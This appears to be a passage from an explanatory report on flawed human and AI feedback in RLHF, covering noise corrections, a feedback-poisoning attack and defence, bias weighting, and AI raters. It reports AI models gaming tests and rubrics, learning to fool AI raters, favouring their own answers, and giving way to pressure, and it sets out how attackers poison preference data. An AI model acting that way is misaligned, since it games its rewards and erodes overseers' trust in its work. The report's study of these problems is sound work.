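Developers rarely know the label error rate e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts it between 5% and 20% for most real datasets, while *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate of 20% to 40%.

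In the earlier example, raters prefer A 90% of the time, but after random flips only 74% of the labels favor A. The table shows how the result of corrected training would vary with the assumed value of e.

| Assumed e | Estimated preference for A | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.30 | 110% | Grows without limit |

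If the assumed rate is too low, some of the distortion remains. If it is too high, the correction can imply an impossible preference, and the loss keeps falling as training pushes the scores further apart.

We can't estimate e, the share of flipped labels, from the labels alone, because a 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped looks the same as a 74% preference with none flipped. Gold questions, which have known answers, could help, but raters probably make fewer mistakes when the answer is obvious, so the estimate may be too low.

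The formula also assumes that flips are equally likely everywhere, but *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement.

Suppose raters flip 40% of the labels on medical questions and none on recipes, and half of the comparisons are medical, so e is 20% overall. Without the flips, raters would prefer the better answer 80% of the time in both subjects. On medical questions, 56% of the labels favour that answer, and the correction raises this only to 60%. On recipes, the correction raises the share from 80%, which was already right, to 100%, which implies an infinite reward difference.

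Correcting for randomly flipped labels can strengthen a mistake that labellers share. If 60% of the labels favour a wrong answer because it sounds confident, a correction that assumes 20% of labels were flipped will raise that share to 67%.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that each comparison's label is flipped, based on the comparison's content and the relation between the two answers. This is more realistic than using one probability for all comparisons, but it makes errors harder to distinguish from preferences. If short answers score low, raters may dislike them or may often misjudge them, and the labels could fit either explanation.

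### Guarantees when only some labels are corrupt

An attacker doesn't choose labels at random, so some methods assume only a limit on how many labels are wrong. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, by Yang, Lyu and colleagues, cites work by Mandal and others (2024) on fixed datasets in which a small part of the data is corrupt.

If 60% of the labels for a single pair favour A, and an attacker can have changed at most 5% of them, then between 55% and 65% favoured A before the attack, so A still wins. If 52% favour A, the original share was between 47% and 57%. The honest majority could have favoured either option, and no method can determine which from these labels alone. A cautious method can then choose the policy with the best worst-case performance.

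A limit on the whole dataset says little about a narrow subject, because an attacker can concentrate all the false labels there.

According to *When Human Preferences Flip*, Bukharin and others (2024) assume that only a few labels are wrong. A method can build this in by adding a separate correction δ to the reward difference in each comparison and a penalty λ|δ| to the loss. With λ = 0.9, training leaves δ at zero unless the model gives the label a probability below 10%. The correction limits how much these unlikely labels can shift the reward scores.

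Such a limit works for occasional mistakes. But if false labels outnumber honest ones on a subject, as in the earlier hotel example, the model may fit the false labels and treat the honest ones as exceptions.

Yang and colleagues, at the University of California, Davis, study online RLHF, in which the system collects feedback while it learns. Their learner compares each behaviour with a fixed reference m times and converts the behaviour's share of wins into a reward. An attacker does not change comparisons involving a target behaviour, but changes the others so that every alternative seems worthless.

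In a simulated grid, moving right had an average reward of 0.8 and moving down 0.2, but under attack the agent learned to move down. The attack needed relatively few changes because the agent soon settled on the target behaviour and rarely tried anything else.

The defence must know C, the largest number of answers the attacker can change for any one behaviour, but not how the attacker chooses them. It raises a share of wins w to

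w + [C / (C + m)](1 − w)

If C is 5 and m is 95, a share of 40% becomes 43%, and 80% becomes 81%. Low scores rise most, which encourages the agent to try behaviour that an attacker may have made look bad. But the order of the scores stays the same, so most of the protection seems to come from making m large enough that C false answers hardly matter.

In the test, the defended agent chose the best action 97.72% of the time, the same as an unattacked agent. But the paper's formulas and settings imply about 8 trillion comparisons for each behaviour, of which the attacker could change about 5 million, or roughly 0.00006%. The test therefore provides little evidence about attacks that alter 1% or 5% of the data.

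### Giving less weight to biased choices

A limit on the number of errors doesn't help when most raters share a bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead vary β, the assumed reliability of the rater, from one comparison to the next. A language model acts as a judge and estimates D, the probability that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then sets

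β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. If the two answers currently have equal scores, the first choice pulls on the reward model about 55 times as strongly as the second.

The estimate depends on both the question and the rater's answer. For example, many people who read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who makes this mistake would get a low β, while one who avoids it would keep nearly full weight.

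The main experiment used questions designed to trigger 29 biases. Each comparison paired the correct answer with a biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on these preferences.

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| Fixed β | About 1.7% |
| β adjusted for bias | 67.6% |

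When simulated raters chose the biased answer five times out of six, the adjusted method still reached 53.5%. The adjustment improved results over fixed β by more than 80 percentage points for biases that the judge identified with over 85% accuracy, but by at most one point for biases it identified with less than 55% accuracy.

Because biased choices lose almost all their weight, a single unbiased choice can outweigh three biased ones. This helps if the judge is right, but it also means the judge largely decides what the model learns. The researchers compared their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with training on the judge's own choices, so it is unclear how much the raters' labels contributed.

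The experiment used simulated raters and questions with right answers, so it also didn't test harder cases, such as a real rater who sincerely prefers a comforting answer that the judge rates as biased. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

### Which method suits which problem?

| Method | Problem it suits | What developers must know | Valid data at risk |
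|---|---|---|---|
| Removing labels that reward models contradict | Noise, including random clicking | That the models don't share the raters' biases | Minority views and difficult cases |
| Removing inconsistent raters | Low effort | Which questions should get the same answer | Ratings from people who are unsure or make fine distinctions |
| Influence functions | A known bias | A set of trusted comparisons without that bias | Correct labels that resemble biased ones |
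| Corrected loss | Random noise | The flip rate | None removed, but a wrong rate distorts the scores |
| Limits on corruption | A small attack | The most labels an attacker can change | None removed, but close preferences may have no effect |
| Adjusting β | A shared bias that a judge can recognise | Which biases to look for, and whether the judge detects them | Sincere choices that look biased |

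Coordinated attacks are the hardest kind of bad feedback to clean out. Attackers who always favour the same hotel will pass a consistency test, and if they outnumber honest raters on hotels, a reward model may flag the honest labels instead. Influence functions could expose the attack if the trusted comparisons covered hotels, but if the attack used a secret trigger phrase, a developer wouldn't know to include it in those comparisons.

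These methods may also miss a rater who copies a chatbot's choices.

Combining filtering methods removes more valid data. If three filters each remove 10% of the good labels independently, together they remove about 27%. If all three tend to remove labels for the same close calls, the total loss will be smaller, but the reward model will have few examples of the difficult cases where human judgement matters most.

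## Would AI raters or automatic checks solve the problem?

The remedies described so far are all ways to get better data from human raters. A company can instead replace the raters, either with an AI model that scores answers against written instructions or with a program that checks whether an answer is right.

An AI rater can follow a short list of general principles or a rubric, which is a separate scoring guide for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a rubric becomes a reward. Suppose the rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for the right dose, 3 for explaining when to see a doctor and 2 for listing side effects. The AI rater decides which criteria an answer meets, and an answer that meets only the first two gets a reward of (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

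An automatic check works where someone already knows the right answer or can test for it. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or runs tests on code, and gives a reward if the answer is right or the code passes.

AI raters and automatic checks don't get tired, rush to earn more or have a business to promote. AI raters also make it pointless for contractors to use chatbots secretly, because the company uses one openly and can choose a good one. But people still write the principles, rubrics, tests and reference answers, or choose the model that writes them, and one biased criterion affects every answer scored with it. However, a company can check a list of criteria much more easily than thousands of individual ratings.

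### Tests that accept wrong answers

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests. Rajan asked language models to write solutions that passed the tests without solving the problem, then checked whether the solutions behaved differently from the reference solution. One model succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and a newer one on 57.8%. One false solution worked only for the exact file names in the test.

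These models were trying to cheat, and they had seen the tests and part of the reference solution, so the rates show what can get past the tests, not how often training rewards a wrong answer. Data that developers had already used to train a coding agent is a better guide to that. In such data, Rajan checked 873 solutions that had passed their tests but differed from the reference code, and AI reviewers judged 6.9% of them wrong.

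Tests can also reject correct answers. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. Repairing tests takes a lot of human work. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a related set, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes each. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the repaired version and found that incorrect solutions still passed the tests for 23 of them.

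A weak test accepts the same wrong solution every time, so its errors are a bias rather than noise. But in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) found that such errors did little lasting damage. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks, using about three tests per task in one version and about 105 in the other. After 400 training steps, the model trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks. The untrained model already made the mistakes that the looser tests rewarded, and training didn't make them more common.

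A larger model might find more loopholes in a longer run, and Zhang makes no claims beyond this scale. Zhang also cites arithmetic experiments in which other researchers deliberately added consistent errors to the reward. Some of these errors made training collapse.

### How closely do AI raters match people?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared the verdicts of 21 AI models with existing labels for correctness and for people's preferences. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), people and AI models judged whether AI agents had been right to act or hold back. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI rater's scores for creative work with those of three people.

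| What the AI models judged | Match with the labels or human raters |
|---|---|
| Which of two answers is objectively correct | 65% to 96%, depending on the model |
| Whether an agent was right to act or hold back | 88% to 97%, depending on the model |
| Which of two chatbot answers experts prefer | 79% to 85%, depending on the model |
| Images, outreach and invented acronyms | Correlations of 0.58, 0.17 and 0.16 |

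The best models do very well where there is a right answer or a clear rule, but a poorly chosen model loses much of this advantage. On preferences, the best agreement after correcting for chance was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With two equally likely outcomes, 85% agreement would give 0.70, so the 0.51 probably also reflects ties, which the percentages leave out.

For preferences, 85% may be close to the limit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. The low correlations for creative work may also partly reflect disagreement among the human raters.

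An AI rater's agreement with people is a good sign only if the people are right. An AI rater that perfectly matched the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study would miss most of the factual errors in confident answers, as the crowdworkers did.

### Errors that every copy repeats

An AI model can repeat the same mistake across all its ratings, while different human raters make partly different mistakes. Norman and colleagues found that some models favour an answer because of its position. When each pair appeared in both orders, the first answer's share of wins differed from 50% by 19 percentage points for Qwen 3 8B and 8 points for GPT-5.4, but only 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can reduce this bias by asking twice with the order swapped. Repeating the question in the same order wouldn't reveal Qwen 3 8B's bias, because it gave nearly the same verdicts each time. Bias towards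 longer answers was very small in all 21 models, though the researchers used only one set of instructions.

A model's preference for its own answers is harder to remove. For *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) collected answers from eight recent models to 620 questions asked by doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did, and all eight showed this bias.

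The models may have favoured their own answers for their content, without recognising the writing as their own. For example, a model that treats a particular blood test as essential will recommend it in its own answer and mark down answers that omit it. The effect on training would be much the same, because a model rated by a copy of itself would be rewarded for its own misconceptions.

Other studies did not find this preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that it disappeared in blind judgements after controlling for other factors, although the material contained few clues about which model had produced it. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4 did not appear to favour another OpenAI model. That task had fairly definite criteria, whereas an overall ranking of medical answers leaves more room for the rating model's own standards to affect the result.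 Using a rater from another company should reduce the problem, but only for misconceptions the two models don't share.

AI raters can also be too decisive. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), they listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict, and the instructions allowed them to take neither side. GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of these it had listed evidence against its own verdict. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. Taking a side can be reasonable if the contrary evidence is weak, but someone who saw only the verdict wouldn't know it existed.

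Zhang cites a proof by Dorner and others that an AI rater can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by at most half when the model being evaluated is at least as accurate as the rater. An evaluation that would otherwise need 1,000 trusted labels would still need at least 500.

### Fifteen AI raters under pressure

Wu ran a companion to the experiment in which people failed to notice swapped answers, this time testing whether AI raters stick to their choices. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of answers from the HH-RLHF dataset and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models almost always corrected the false claim, accepting it in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases.

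The nine models did much better than the people, but they could still read their earlier replies. When Wu first asked for a choice without reasons, four of the fifteen models became significantly more likely to accept the false version. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its original choice was still in the conversation.

In another version, Wu described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Thirteen models switched at a median rate of 91%; a coding error invalidated this version for the other two. Wu gave no argument for the other answer, so the models had no new evidence for switching.

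In ordinary training, nobody argues with an AI rater after it has chosen, so 91% is not an error rate for its labels. The result matters more if the answer itself can contain the pressure. Mahmoud and colleagues cite work in which models in training learned to fool AI raters by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

Wu tested models released up to 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Llama and Qwen. Nobody appears to have published the same test on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether newer AI raters give way as easily.

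### Learning to satisfy the rubric

Training can exploit an AI rater's mistakes, just as it can exploit a reward model's. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with rubrics, then had three stronger AI models check which criteria its answers really met. When GPT-4o-mini was the rater in the medical training, the share of newly rewarded criteria that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger rater, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

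A stronger rater can't make up for an incomplete rubric. When the stronger rater was used for medical training, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

About 90% of the rubric points were for including something, so a model can gain points by adding material. It is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could be wrong or misleading.

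The checkers were also AI models, so the experiment doesn't show which answers people would have preferred. The researchers work for Scale AI, which supplies human raters and so has a commercial interest in the question.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Leaving out 30% to 50% worked best. This makes a rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any criteria that the rubric's author forgot.

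### What does user feedback add?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that AI raters miss some of the problems users complain about. If they are right, companies that use AI raters still have a reason to collect user complaints.

The researchers started with answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model plant four kinds of error, making 2,000 faulty answers. In one example, a database command that should have deleted inactive accounts would instead delete every account. For each error, the same model wrote a complaint, as if from a user, explaining how to fix it. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the answers with and without the complaints. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

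Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each revision dealt with the complaint. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem and the other did not.

| Complaints and revising model | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | AI rater chose the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
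| Invented, Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The paper's text gives slightly lower repair rates for the second row, 43% and 78%.) The AI rater could also declare a tie, so 34% is not necessarily worse than guessing between the two revisions. Still, training on its verdicts would often fail to reward a revision for fixing the problem.

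But the paper's title overstates the result. When the AI rater compared the original answers with the faulty versions, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. It could therefore detect most of the planted errors when little else differed, but it often missed them when the revisions had also changed other things.

In the invented half of the study, AI models wrote the errors, complaints and revisions, and judged the results. Human annotators checked samples of the AI verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem. Chance-corrected agreement between the annotators and the AI was 0.81 for the invented complaints but only 0.24 for the real ones, so the results from real conversations are weak evidence. A revision made with a complaint is also more likely to do what the complaint asks, even when the user is wrong.

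The researchers excluded about half of the real complaints because they didn't apply to everyone. For example, a user who had asked for a pasta recipe might later say it should be vegan, which only the user could have told the chatbot.

### Which ratings still need people?

The case for replacing human raters depends on the task.

| Task | Best reason to replace human raters | Best reason to keep people involved |
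|---|---|---|
| Maths and code | A program can check every attempt cheaply and has nothing to gain from the result | People have to find and repair faulty tests |
| Factual questions | The best AI raters are highly accurate and don't get tired | AI models may share a misconception, and rubrics leave things out |
| Creative work | People often disagree about it too | AI scores can have little relation to human ones |
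| Personal needs and values | An AI rater can apply the same written principles every time | People know what they want and can object to the principles |

For questions about values, Coyne's distinction between raters' roles matters more than how accurate the raters are. An AI rater can stand in for a company's designers by applying their principles, but it can't give the public authority over those principles, however well it predicts what most people would choose.

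Outsiders can't tell how far companies have replaced human raters with AI. *Rubric Dropout* describes rubrics with AI raters as a standard way to train models on tasks without checkable answers. But people were still reviewing ChatGPT's replies in September 2026, according to the 404 Media reports, so companies are using both.

AI raters and automatic checks also rely heavily on human work. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations for testing chatbots, and contractors like the one circe describes write maths questions. If a contractor invented a mistake in a model's reasoning to get paid, and the false correction became the reference answer, an automatic check would reject every correct answer.
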